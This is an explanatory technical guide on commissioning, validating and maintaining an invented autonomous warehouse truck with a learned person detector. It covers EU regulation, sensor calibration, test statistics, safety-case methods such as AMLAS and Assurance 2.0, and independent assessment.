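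Those amendments came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act would have imposed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machines, in addition to those in the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, such as those on classification and real-world testing. The European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

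| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and machinery leaves the AI Act's main high-risk regime |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect manufacturers' duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Until the EU recognises machinery standards that cover AI, manufacturers may rely on standards recognised under the AI Act.

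Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the removal of machinery from the main regime concerning, because workers can die if AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, is less concerned. Its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, but says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The dates support EUROGIP for now, because the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products also start on 2 August 2028 and workers lose no protection before then. They would lose some afterwards if the Commission finished late or wrote weaker rules.

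The change means that a warehouse's duties will come mainly from workplace safety law. The AI Act also places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system, but the Commission does not have to carry over the articles that contain them. The Machinery Regulation lets member states decide how to protect people during installation and use, as long as national rules do not allow modifications that conflict with the Regulation.

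### An employer's duties in Great Britain

In Great Britain, for example, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to choose equipment that suits the conditions on their premises, to maintain it, and to train the people who use it. If the equipment's safety depends on the installation conditions, the employer must also have it inspected after installation and before its first use, and again after assembly at a new site.

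The truck meets that description because its safety depends on the floor, the lighting and the angle of its camera. The employer keeps this duty even if an integrator does all the work. However, the regulations are older than any neural network in a safety function and don't list what to inspect on one. An inspector used to forklifts would check the brakes and forks but might not ask about the camera's pitch, so the employer needs the manufacturer's tolerances to comply meaningfully.

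### Assessing the risks on site

Commissioning starts with a risk assessment of the actual building. The manufacturer has already analysed the hazards of a typical warehouse, and the integrator must walk the truck's routes with the user during every shift to find out how this one differs.

The most important number to collect is how often people cross the truck's path. If they cross five times an hour on average instead of the assumed two, a truck that only just met the original requirement would cause 2.5 serious injuries per million operating hours. The integrator can bring the risk back down without changing the model, by moving the route or closing an aisle to pedestrians.

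The R15.08 draft distinguishes people who have a task to do with the robot, such as loading it, from people who simply encounter it, and notes that such encounters are not necessarily misuse. An integrator therefore cannot dismiss a picker who takes a short cut through the truck's aisle as a rule-breaker, and people will take that short cut if it saves them two minutes.

The draft also requires the integrator to divide the site into zones and document how people can safely enter each one. In the warehouse, the truck might slow down in most aisles and share them with pickers, while a narrow aisle without room to step aside is for the truck alone. Mechanics who lie on the floor beside the conveyor need a procedure that locks the truck out of their zone, because the ODD does not cover them.

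### Comparing the site with the ODD

Next, the integrator checks each limit in the ODD against conditions in the building, preferably with instruments. A manager who says that the lights are always on may not know that motion sensors turn them off in the back aisles.

| Condition in the ODD | What the integrator finds | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | Motion sensors switch lights off in empty aisles | Keep the lights on along the truck's route |
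| Dry floor | Rain blows in near dock door 3 | End the route 10 metres before the door |
| Adults only | School groups visit twice a year | Park the truck during visits |
| People at least half visible | Staff stack pallets at the ends of aisles | Mark no-stacking areas and slow the truck there |

The R15.08 draft warns that mirrors, glass doors, very dark materials and highly reflective objects can disturb the sensors that protect people. Many warehouses have convex mirrors at blind corners to help forklift drivers see who is coming, so a safety measure for one kind of vehicle may create a hazard for another. The draft also has the integrator document which future changes to the site are not allowed. Otherwise, a facilities manager could install a glass door without knowing that it can disturb the sensors.

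The integrator can drive the truck manually along its routes for a week, record the camera footage and compare the network's detections with labels that people add afterwards. The comparison will show how the network performs on the site as a whole, which a checklist cannot show. If the network misses a much larger share of crouching pickers than in the manufacturer's tests, the site differs from the test conditions in some way that nobody has listed, and the truck should not start work until someone has explained the difference.

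Hospitals provide the best-known measurements of what can happen without such a check. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 for how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

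The gap reflects more than the change of site, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. If so, the study is even more relevant to commissioning, because it shows how an untuned installation can perform. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the 2021 figures describe a superseded version. Local training should reduce the mismatch, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a hospital cannot simply rely on another's test results.

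Poor light caused a different kind of failure in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes an eye-screening system from Google, studied in 11 clinics, that rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to assess. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly. Rejecting a bad picture is safer than guessing, but patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes far away. A truck that stops whenever its picture is poor would similarly block aisles for much of the day in a dim warehouse.

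### Mounting and calibrating the sensors

The camera detects where a person appears in the picture, and the truck's software converts that into a distance. A common method uses the angle at which the camera looks down at the person's feet:

distance = camera height / tan(angle below horizontal)

The truck's camera is 2 metres above the floor, so the feet of a person 8 metres away are 14.0° below horizontal (tan 14.0° ≈ 2/8). If the camera points 2° further down than the software assumes, the person appears higher in the picture. The software then calculates an angle of 12.0° and a distance of 2 / tan 12.0°, or about 9.4 metres. The detector still finds the person, but the software places them 1.4 metres too far away.

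| True distance | Calculated if the camera points 2° too low | Calculated if it points 2° too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 m | 2.50 m | 2.17 m |
| 4 m | 4.4 m | 3.7 m |
| 8 m | 9.4 m | 7.0 m |
| 12 m | 15.3 m | 9.9 m |

If the camera points too high, the truck brakes early, and staff will report the nuisance. If it points too low, the truck brakes late, and nobody may notice until someone is in the way. The distance error is smaller at close range but still matters. The truck needs 2.33 metres to stop from full speed. If it starts its emergency stop when the calculated distance is 2.33 metres, the person is actually 2.17 metres away, and the truck hits them at about 0.7 m/s.

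An error of 2° is easy to make. A burr or a misplaced washer could cause it by lifting one end of a 10-centimetre bracket by 3.5 millimetres. The manufacturer's tolerance of 0.2° leaves an error of about 12 centimetres at 8 metres, but a technician cannot judge so small an angle by eye.

A better method is to place a target at several measured distances and compare each with the distance the system calculates. A check at one distance is not enough, because a technician can correct the result there without removing the underlying error. Suppose the system calculates 9.4 metres for a target at 8 metres, and the technician corrects this by changing the camera height in the settings from 2 metres to 1.71. The system now gives the right distance for the target at 8 metres, but it calculates 13.0 metres for one at 12 metres and 3.7 for one at 4. The check should also include a run with the rated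 load, which may tilt the whole truck.

Sideways errors also matter, because a camera that points 2° to one side shifts the measured position of a person 8 metres away by 28 centimetres. That is enough to place someone at the edge of the truck's path outside it. The laser scanner needs its own alignment check. If it sits 20 centimetres above the floor and tilts up by 2°, its beam is 28 centimetres high at 2.33 metres and may pass over a mechanic lying down. One knock from a forklift could misalign both the scanner and the camera, which is a reason to mount them on separate parts of the truck.

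Car repairs provide some evidence of how often such work goes wrong. Many cars have cameras and radars that need calibration after a repair or a windscreen replacement. In 2023, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a survey of owners whose crash-prevention systems, blind-spot detection or cameras had been repaired. About half said that at least one of these had problems afterwards. The survey relied on owners' reports rather than measurements of sensor alignment, and poor calibration is only one possible cause of the problems. Drivers are also unlikely to notice a camera that makes the car brake slightly late, so the survey may have missed the most dangerous errors.

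### Connecting the truck to the rest of the site

The truck exchanges signals with a fleet computer, doors, conveyors, chargers and perhaps the fire alarm. Each of these interfaces joins products whose makers may never have worked together. Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking in Tempe was a failure at this kind of interface. The R15.08 draft requires the handbook to cover the interfaces between all components, including equipment already in the building.

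Integrators can test an interface by creating faults and unusual conditions. For example, they can unplug the network while the truck is moving, hold a door half open, or set off the fire alarm with the truck parked in front of an exit. They should write down the safe response to each case before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the truck did.

The remote supervisor's screen also needs testing. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by CEMA, which represents European makers of agricultural machinery, explains that the EU's new rules for autonomous mobile machinery provide for a supervisor who receives information and alerts and can stop and restart the machine. The integrator should check that, before restarting the truck, the supervisor can see anyone crouching close to it.

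Loading stations and chargers need particular care because the truck drives close to fixed structures there. Pratt notes that Part 1 of R15.08 allows a robot to suspend its detection of people when it moves slower than 0.3 m/s, because it could not dock otherwise. At that speed it can still trap someone against a conveyor. The draft of Part 2 therefore requires sufficient space around stations and a review of the planned tasks to eliminate places where people could be trapped or crushed.

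### Testing the stops

The manufacturer's stopping distance of 2.33 metres assumes a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². A smooth or dusty floor may give the tyres less grip. If the truck decelerates at only 1 m/s², it travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking, 3 metres in total. To stop within 2.33 metres on that floor, it would have to travel no faster than about 1.7 m/s. The integrator should measure the stopping distance on the most slippery part of the route, with the heaviest load. MiR's *Train users*, a training guide for its warehouse robots, likewise assigns brake tests with a full payload to the people who commission them.

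The R15.08 draft requires tests in automatic mode on the actual site, with test pieces in place of people. The test pieces represent adults standing, sitting, kneeling or lying face down, including several postures that street images rarely contain. They work well for a laser scanner, which responds to any solid object that is large enough. They are less suitable for a neural network trained on pictures of people. The network may miss a grey dummy but recognise a real picker, or recognise a dummy in a bright new safety vest but miss a picker in a dark coat.

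Integrators can test detection and braking separately. With the truck's drive disabled, employees in their usual clothes can crouch, kneel and carry boxes in front of it while someone records the network's output. The integrators can then test braking by driving the truck towards a dummy that the network reliably recognises.

The two protections also need separate tests. If the laser scanner stops the truck every time, a failed camera will go unnoticed. The integrator should switch off the scanner's stop signal and run the tests with the camera alone, then do the reverse. Afterwards a second person should confirm that both are working again, in case someone forgot to re-enable one.

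Stop tests on site can find gross errors, such as a loose bracket, a wrong speed limit or a floor that is too slippery. Confirming a miss probability of one in 20,000 requires the statistical methods of validation, because even 20 successful stops in a row are too few.

### Training the people who will meet the truck

Training comes last because it depends on the findings from the earlier steps. MiR divides people into four groups. Commissioners set up the robot and assess the risks. Operators maintain it and change its missions, and direct users load it and assign it work. Everyone else nearby is an indirect user and still needs a short briefing.

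Direct users should learn where the safety functions fall short. MiR's list for them includes identifying obstacles that the robot cannot detect, dealing with dirty or blocked sensors, and recognising when the safety functions are insufficient. Pickers in the truck's warehouse should know that the truck may miss someone mostly hidden behind a rack. Explaining this is uncomfortable for a manufacturer, but a picker who has only ever seen the truck stop will reasonably assume that it always stops.

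The briefing for visitors should cover restarts as well as stops. MiR tells them that a robot that has stopped for a person will start again when the area in front of it is clear. With a learned detector, "clear" means the network no longer detects anyone. A lorry driver who stops the truck by standing in front of it and then bends down to pick up a delivery note may go undetected and still be in its path when it starts to move.

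## Validating the complete system and judging the safety case

In the invented example, 20 successful stops in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the truck misses fewer than 14 per cent of the people who cross its path. The target is one miss in 20,000 crossings.

Verification checks that a stage of the work met its own requirements, and validation checks that the finished system is safe in its intended use. Machine-learning teams also use "validation" for a check during training that they use to decide when to stop. ISO/IEC warn that the two meanings are quite different, so a model that a supplier calls "validated" may never have been tested in a truck.

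### Beyond the model's test score

A truck could hit people even if its network found every person in every test picture. It may need 3 metres to stop on a dusty floor instead of 2.33, the picture may arrive late, or a supervisor may restart the truck while a picker crouches in front of it. Validation therefore has to cover the whole safety function, from light entering the camera to the truck stopping and staying stopped until the person has left.

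The assumptions behind the target also need checking. The integrator has already counted how often people cross the truck's path. The assumption that only one failure to stop in 100 causes a serious injury is much harder to check, because the team can't test it by letting the truck hit people. They can estimate the figure from impact speeds and the site's records of near misses with forklifts, but only roughly. If the true figure is one in 30, a truck that only just meets its target causes 3.3 serious injuries per million operating hours instead of one.

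### Simulation, site tests and supervised operation

In a simulation, the team can have a picker step out one metre ahead of the truck ten thousand times, add a weak brake or a frozen camera, and know exactly where the picker was each time. ISO/IEC count these as advantages of simulation, but they also want the team to show that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the faults in question, contains no serious programming errors and gives results that match reality.

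The hard part of simulation is matching reality. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* warns that simulators often neglect sensor noise such as reflections, and that changes in friction as parts wear are very difficult to simulate. A good check is to run the same scenes in the simulator and on site and compare the results scene by scene. If the network misses 4 people out of 200 in both places, but different people in each, the totals agree even though the simulator has not predicted anything useful.

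Physical tests expose the system to dust, hardware delays and sensor noise even if nobody thought to include them, and ISO/IEC value such tests for revealing hazards that the analysis missed. However, they are slow. A crew that stages one crossing in front of a truck every two minutes would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, for 60,000 crossings. ISO/IEC suggest dividing the work by testing stopping repeatedly on site and testing the detection of people on a large set of data.

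Supervised operation exposes the network to real people in real light. In shadow mode, a person drives while the network processes the camera's images without controlling anything. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) calls components that run this way, or inside a protective envelope, "safe probes". But shadow mode doesn't test the truck braking on its own, and people may behave differently when they can make eye contact with a driver.

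When the truck drives itself under supervision, it can be hard to tell what would have happened without an intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, when a supervisor presses the stop button, the truck might have stopped by itself half a second later. The team can reconstruct the missing outcome from the logs, but the result depends on the model the team uses.

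### How many crossings without a miss

If the truck misses each person with probability *p*, and the crossings are independent, the chance of *n* crossings in a row without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants a test that a truck at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁵, this gives about 59,900 crossings. At two crossings per hour, that takes about 30,000 operating hours, which is nearly three and a half years for one truck running day and night, or about two months for 20 trucks.

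Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same result in the form of a rule of thumb. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 failure-free demands for 95 per cent confidence and 4,600 for 99 per cent. A claim ten times stricter takes ten times as many. The amount of testing therefore depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard for road vehicles, does not prescribe one. Raising confidence from the roughly two in three used in that standard to 99 per cent multiplies the test distance by 4.6.

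The test can also fail a truck that is better than the target. The table shows how many crossings the team needs if it allows a few misses, and how often such a truck would pass.

| Misses allowed | Crossings needed | Operating hours | Chance of passing if the truck is twice as good as the target | Chance if it is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,900 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 94,900 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
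| 2 | 125,900 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

The team must choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one at crossing 40,000 and then decides to allow one, a truck at the limit has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a Bayesian alternative that estimates the failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). Twenty clean stops give 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, and 59,900 clean crossings give about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. These are best estimates, not upper limits, so a team should not compare them with the target as if they had 95 per cent confidence.

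### Why 60,000 crossings can count for far fewer

Ladkin and Littlewood allow this arithmetic only if the trials are independent, the failure probability stays constant, the inputs have exactly the same distribution as in future use, and someone notices every failure. They show why the distributions must be identical with the example of software that has a hidden maintenance mode. Its operating records contain no example of the input that switches this mode on. If that input occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. For the truck, a delivery of black winter jackets could change the inputs enough to matter.

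Repeated scenes are a more common problem. Suppose a crew stages 300 scenes and runs each one 200 times, for 60,000 runs in all. If a scene always gives the same result, the crew has really run 300 tests, and a clean record supports a miss probability of only about 1 per cent. If the repeats vary a little, a standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough equivalent number of independent tests:

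equivalent tests = runs / (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

With 200 repeats and a correlation of 0.1, the 60,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 2,900 independent ones. That supports a claim of one miss in 1,000, which is 20 times too weak. Repeated trials on a real site also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a few dozen pickers cross the path repeatedly in the same clothes.

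Unnoticed failures weaken the result in proportion. If footage reviewers overlook half of the truck's misses, 59,900 crossings with no recorded misses support only a claim of at most one miss in 10,000 crossings.

Salako and Muhammad studied the case where an assessor doubts that the trials are independent. Their method takes the least favourable view consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. As failure-free results accumulate, confidence first rises, then falls and eventually approaches zero. It falls because a poor system could also produce an extremely long clean run if conditions stayed easy, such as during months in which nobody crouches. More results from the same conditions can't show whether the system is good or the conditions were easy, so the team should vary the conditions.

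They also found that a vague failure log can make a system look better than it is. In one illustrative case, a classifier failed once after about 900 billion correct answers. If the log recorded whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, the assessor needed about ten trillion more correct answers to regain the lost confidence. If the log recorded only that a failure had occurred, about a thousandth as many seemed to be enough. The truck's log should therefore always distinguish a needless stop from a missed person.

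#### Testing the difficult situations separately

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends drawing test cases at random in the proportions expected in operation, and notes that existing test sets often do not match them. Herd and colleagues divide the operational design domain into situations, estimate performance in each, and combine the results, weighted by how often each situation occurs. They consider a single failure probability for all conditions too crude.

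This helps to find weaknesses, but it does not necessarily reduce the testing needed for the proof. Suppose people crouch in 1 per cent of the truck's crossings, and the team reserves half of the allowance for them. The truck is then allowed to miss one crouching person in 400, which takes about 1,200 clean crossings to show. A crew can stage those in a 40-hour week, whereas collecting as many by chance would take 120,000 ordinary crossings. But the other 99 per cent of crossings now have only half of the allowance, so they require nearly 119,000 clean crossings as well. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) likewise reaches no universal conclusion on whether chosen scenarios or accumulated mileage provide better evidence for automated vehicles.

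### Why separate tests of camera and scanner are not enough

The truck has two means of stopping, so a manufacturer might test them separately. About 3,000 clean crossings show that the camera channel misses no more than one person in 1,000, and another 3,000 show the same for the laser scanner. If the channels fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, which is 50 times better than the target, with a tenth of the testing. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this argument for cars with two separate sensing channels, each able to support safe driving alone. It also explains that a car that merges all its sensors into one channel loses this independence, because mud on the camera lens can then spoil the combined picture.

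Separate tests contain no information about whether the channels fail together. The two invented trucks in this table would perform equally well in them.

| | Failures are independent | The same crossings defeat both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Scanner misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both miss | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serious injuries per million operating hours | 0.0002 | 2 |

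In the right-hand column, a stack of pallets might hide people from both sensors until they step out. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two protections counted as independent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration errors, which can shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally, and software faults that delay or corrupt data before the system combines it.

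Using two neural networks would make independence even harder to defend. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports experiments in which networks could make related errors even when they received different data, such as views of an object from different directions. The paper calls these results preliminary and not directly applicable to sensors as different as cameras and radar. The truck's conventional scanner probably shares fewer weaknesses with the camera than a second network would, but someone still has to measure how many they share.

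The team can measure how often the scanner catches people the camera misses by recording both sensors during the same crossings. Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000, and the scanner must catch at least 95 per cent of those people to meet the target. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 camera misses in a row in which the scanner detects the person. Collecting that many misses would take about 59,000 crossings, almost as many as testing the whole truck directly would take. Staging scenes that might defeat both sensors is a faster way to find shared weaknesses, but the results don't show how often those scenes occur.

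### How a safety case joins the evidence

Most manufacturers cannot collect 60,000 representative crossings before the first sale, so they have to combine test results with other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the truck's safety case, the objective is no more than one serious injury per million operating hours, and the scope is one warehouse with its operational design domain (ODD).

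| Evidence about | Example for the truck | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Stops within 2.33 metres on the most slippery floor with the heaviest load | Whether the truck notices the person |
| The component | The network finds crouching pickers in test images from every aisle | Whether the installed camera supplies similar images |
| Operation | No misses in several months of shadow mode | Whether the next months will be similar |

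The safety argument has to connect the pieces of evidence. For example, good test images support a claim about the truck only if the installed model is the one that was tested, the camera points at the right angle and the aisles are as bright as in the images. A reviewer who reads each test report separately will not notice a missing connection.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, each with a reusable pattern for the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* counts 34 pieces of evidence that a team produces across these stages.

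| Stage | What the team has to justify | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements fall to the component | The network's share of the allowance, given the scanner |
| 2. Requirements | How those become measurable requirements for the model | A maximum miss rate for people at least half visible |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough crouching pickers from each aisle |
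| 4. Learning | Why the developers chose this model | Results of internal tests on rival versions |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on unseen data | Tests by people who did not develop it |
| 6. Deployment | That the system stays safe with the model installed | Site scenarios, and a log of expected errors and the responses to them |

Teams often go back a stage. If they find during verification that the network misses people in dim light, they may have to collect more data or change the requirement.

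AMLAS deliberately covers only the component. Its first argument rests on the explicit assumption that the component's requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to support. Uber could therefore have completed all six stages for the Tempe car's classifier without discovering that nobody had written a requirement about jaywalkers. AMLAS also calls for evidence that the test platform represents the operational one, but it does not develop this part of the argument, which can be the weakest, as the failures of converted models show. The method focuses mainly on models trained in advance from labelled examples.

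### Assurance 2.0 and an objection that defeats a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is a method for safety cases of any kind. It requires anyone writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or its support might fail, and to record how they dealt with each one. It also limits arguments to five kinds of step: making a vague claim specific, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a result, and bringing in evidence. Side claims state what must be true for a step to hold.

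Here is one invented claim about the truck.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The truck rarely fails to notice people in this warehouse |
| Specific claim | It misses a person on no more than one crossing in 20,000 |
| Evidence | Twenty trucks recorded 60,000 crossings from May to July without a miss |
| Calculation | A clean record over 59,900 independent crossings supports the limit with 95 per cent confidence |
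| Side claims | The crossings were independent, reviewers would have noticed any miss, and May to July represent the whole year |
| Defeater | On winter mornings, low sun shines through the dock door for about 20 minutes, and the trucks recorded none of those mornings |

The defeater undercuts the claim by removing some of its support, without showing that the claim is false. A recorded collision in low sun would rebut the claim directly.

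Twenty minutes a day for three months is about 30 hours, or 0.34 per cent of the year. Strong sunlight can disturb laser scanners as well as cameras. If a truck that worked near the door missed only one person in 50 during those minutes, its average miss rate over the year would rise by about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than its whole allowance. The team therefore can't dismiss the objection as a rare case. It could record crossings on winter mornings, hang a curtain in the doorway, or keep the trucks away from the dock at those times and narrow the claim accordingly.

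Researchers disagree about how to express the confidence that remains. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to count resolved defeaters, so that 9|10 means nine out of ten have been resolved. In such a count, a defeater about the winter sun has the same weight as one about a missing signature. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recounts Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence. That seems right, though it leaves a manager who must approve or reject the truck without a simple threshold.

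### What recent applications left unproved

Hawkins's 2025 document on a road-sign detector openly describes its compromises. The detector is for British roads, but its images come from Germany. Hawkins removed irrelevant German signs and argued that the target vehicle's camera, though different, had comparable performance and the same resolution. The selected model kept its required score until artificial haze reached a level of 0.5. The test was meant to show how the detector would compare with a competent driver in real fog, but the result doesn't establish that. Hawkins also left hardware faults and ordinary software faults in the vehicle's computer to other parts of the safety case.

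SMIRK, the experimental braking system, has a complete published AMLAS case, but it runs in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, and its example vehicle is also simulated. Such models have no fixed set of labelled examples, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets. The vehicle has to reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6. Another requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that collisions may occur in at most a tenth of missions, but a literal reader could accept a vehicle that avoids the obstacle only a tenth of the time. Both thresholds are suitable for a demonstration but far too weak for a machine that operates near people.

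*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to cars in which AI handles the whole task from camera to steering. The team, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divided the safety case into requirements, testing and the period after release, then searched each part for issues under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The headings make it less likely that a team forgets a whole subject, but they can't prove that the case is complete, because an analyst can write something under "environment" and still not think of floodwater. The paper also lists measuring confidence and handling remaining doubts as weaknesses of Assurance 2.0.

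### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

The developer usually writes the safety case, after spending years and a great deal of money on the product. People in that position tend to look for evidence that they were right. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with weak guidance on building arguments and dependence on the culture of regulation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports a related criticism, that safety cases can give false reassurance because adequate ones are very difficult to write and review.

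Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that authors can counter the bias by looking for defeaters and by writing countercases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an incident in which a hostile test exposed a false claim. A developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals in its software, and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. More documents from the developer would not have revealed the dependence, because the developer sincerely believed the claim.

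That incident only partly supports the reply, because outsiders found the defeater. Authors who search for objections to their own case can choose ones they already know how to answer, and a long list of resolved objections makes the case look stronger than it is. The method is also little used. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study in which at most two of 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. A manufacturer that takes the criticism seriously should pay someone outside the project to write the countercase.

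### The independent assessor

IEC 61508 requires sufficiently independent people to assess functional safety at several points in the lifecycle. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says the purpose is to guard against self-confirmation as well as technical error, and warns that many organisations discover too late that their assessors are not independent enough. Intertek sells such assessments, but the standard does set a graded requirement for independence, part of which appears in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

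| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
| 3 | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the standard treats new technology, complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs as reasons to choose the stricter one, and a learned model will often involve all three. For the early stages of the lifecycle, the standard bases the required independence on how serious the consequences could be, so the truck's loose numerical target does not exempt it. A separate part of the same company can qualify as an independent organisation if it has its own management and resources, according to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces guidance from the IEC.

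Whoever does the work should ask at least these questions about the truck:

- Which people and movements does the requirement exclude, and what protects those people?
- How many independent crossings remain after the team has allowed for repeated scenes and familiar faces?
- If someone hides known misses in the footage, how many do the reviewers find?
- Did the team record the camera and the scanner during the same crossings?
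- Did the tests use the installed model file, camera and settings?
- In which scenes do the simulator and the site give different results?
- Who measured the number of crossings per hour, and when?
- Which defeaters remain open, and who accepted them?
- How many times did the team start the test again?

The last answer can change what a clean record means. Suppose the team makes a small correction after each miss and restarts the count, but the corrections achieve nothing. A truck at the limit then still has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, and a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

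## Operating and maintaining the system

A clean test record describes the truck and the warehouse as they were during the tests. After that, dirt builds up on the lens, forklifts knock the camera, relay contacts corrode and pickers get used to the truck. Routine work keeps the truck close to its validated condition and gives staff a chance to notice when this is no longer enough to keep it safe.

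This is a possible schedule for the invented truck:

| Task | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the lights, floor and route with the operational design domain (ODD) | Start of every shift | A dark aisle, a wet patch or pallets stacked at a corner |
| Clean the camera lens and scanner window | Every shift | Scratches or a loose mounting |
| Check that the scanner alone can stop the truck | Every day | A failed scanner |
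| Check the camera's distances against fixed targets | Every month and after any collision | A knocked camera |
| Test the backup stop relay | Every year | Contacts that no longer open |
| Review the log of crossings, stops and near misses | Every week | More people than assumed, or more misses |

IET recommends standard operating procedures that specify what each user must do, how and when. The procedures should also name the person who acts on each finding. For example, a cleaner who finds a cracked lens at 5 a.m. needs to know who can take the truck out of service at that hour.

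### Keeping the truck within its limits

A manager who is short of drivers in December may send the truck across the yard even if the written ODD forbids it. If the trip goes well, the manager will need less reason to do it again. A virtual fence in the truck's software can keep it out of the yard, and a light sensor can stop it when the aisle lights fail. Other limits, such as keeping children out, depend on the staff.

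The site also has to check the log against the safety target's assumption of two crossings per hour.

Maintenance can take a truck outside its limits. IET warns that a technician may download a configuration meant for a different machine, which could give the truck the wrong camera height. IET also calls for regular security patches, but only in line with the policy for rechecking safety after a change. Patching quickly can conflict with rechecking safety, so the site should decide in advance whether a truck keeps working while an urgent patch is outstanding.

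### Looking after the sensors

The network's input can change while the warehouse stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras and worn mountings that vibrate among the causes. Cleaning the lens every shift is a reasonable start, but the right interval depends on the site. The truck can record how sharp its pictures are just before each cleaning. If these pictures are less sharp than any in the validation tests, the lens needs cleaning more often.

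A technician who replaces a scratched lens may also change the focus and the camera angle. IET expects recalibration to stay within limits that the team has shown to be safe, and to be followed by new tests. For the truck, the team would repeat the distance checks from commissioning and several stops before it returns to work.

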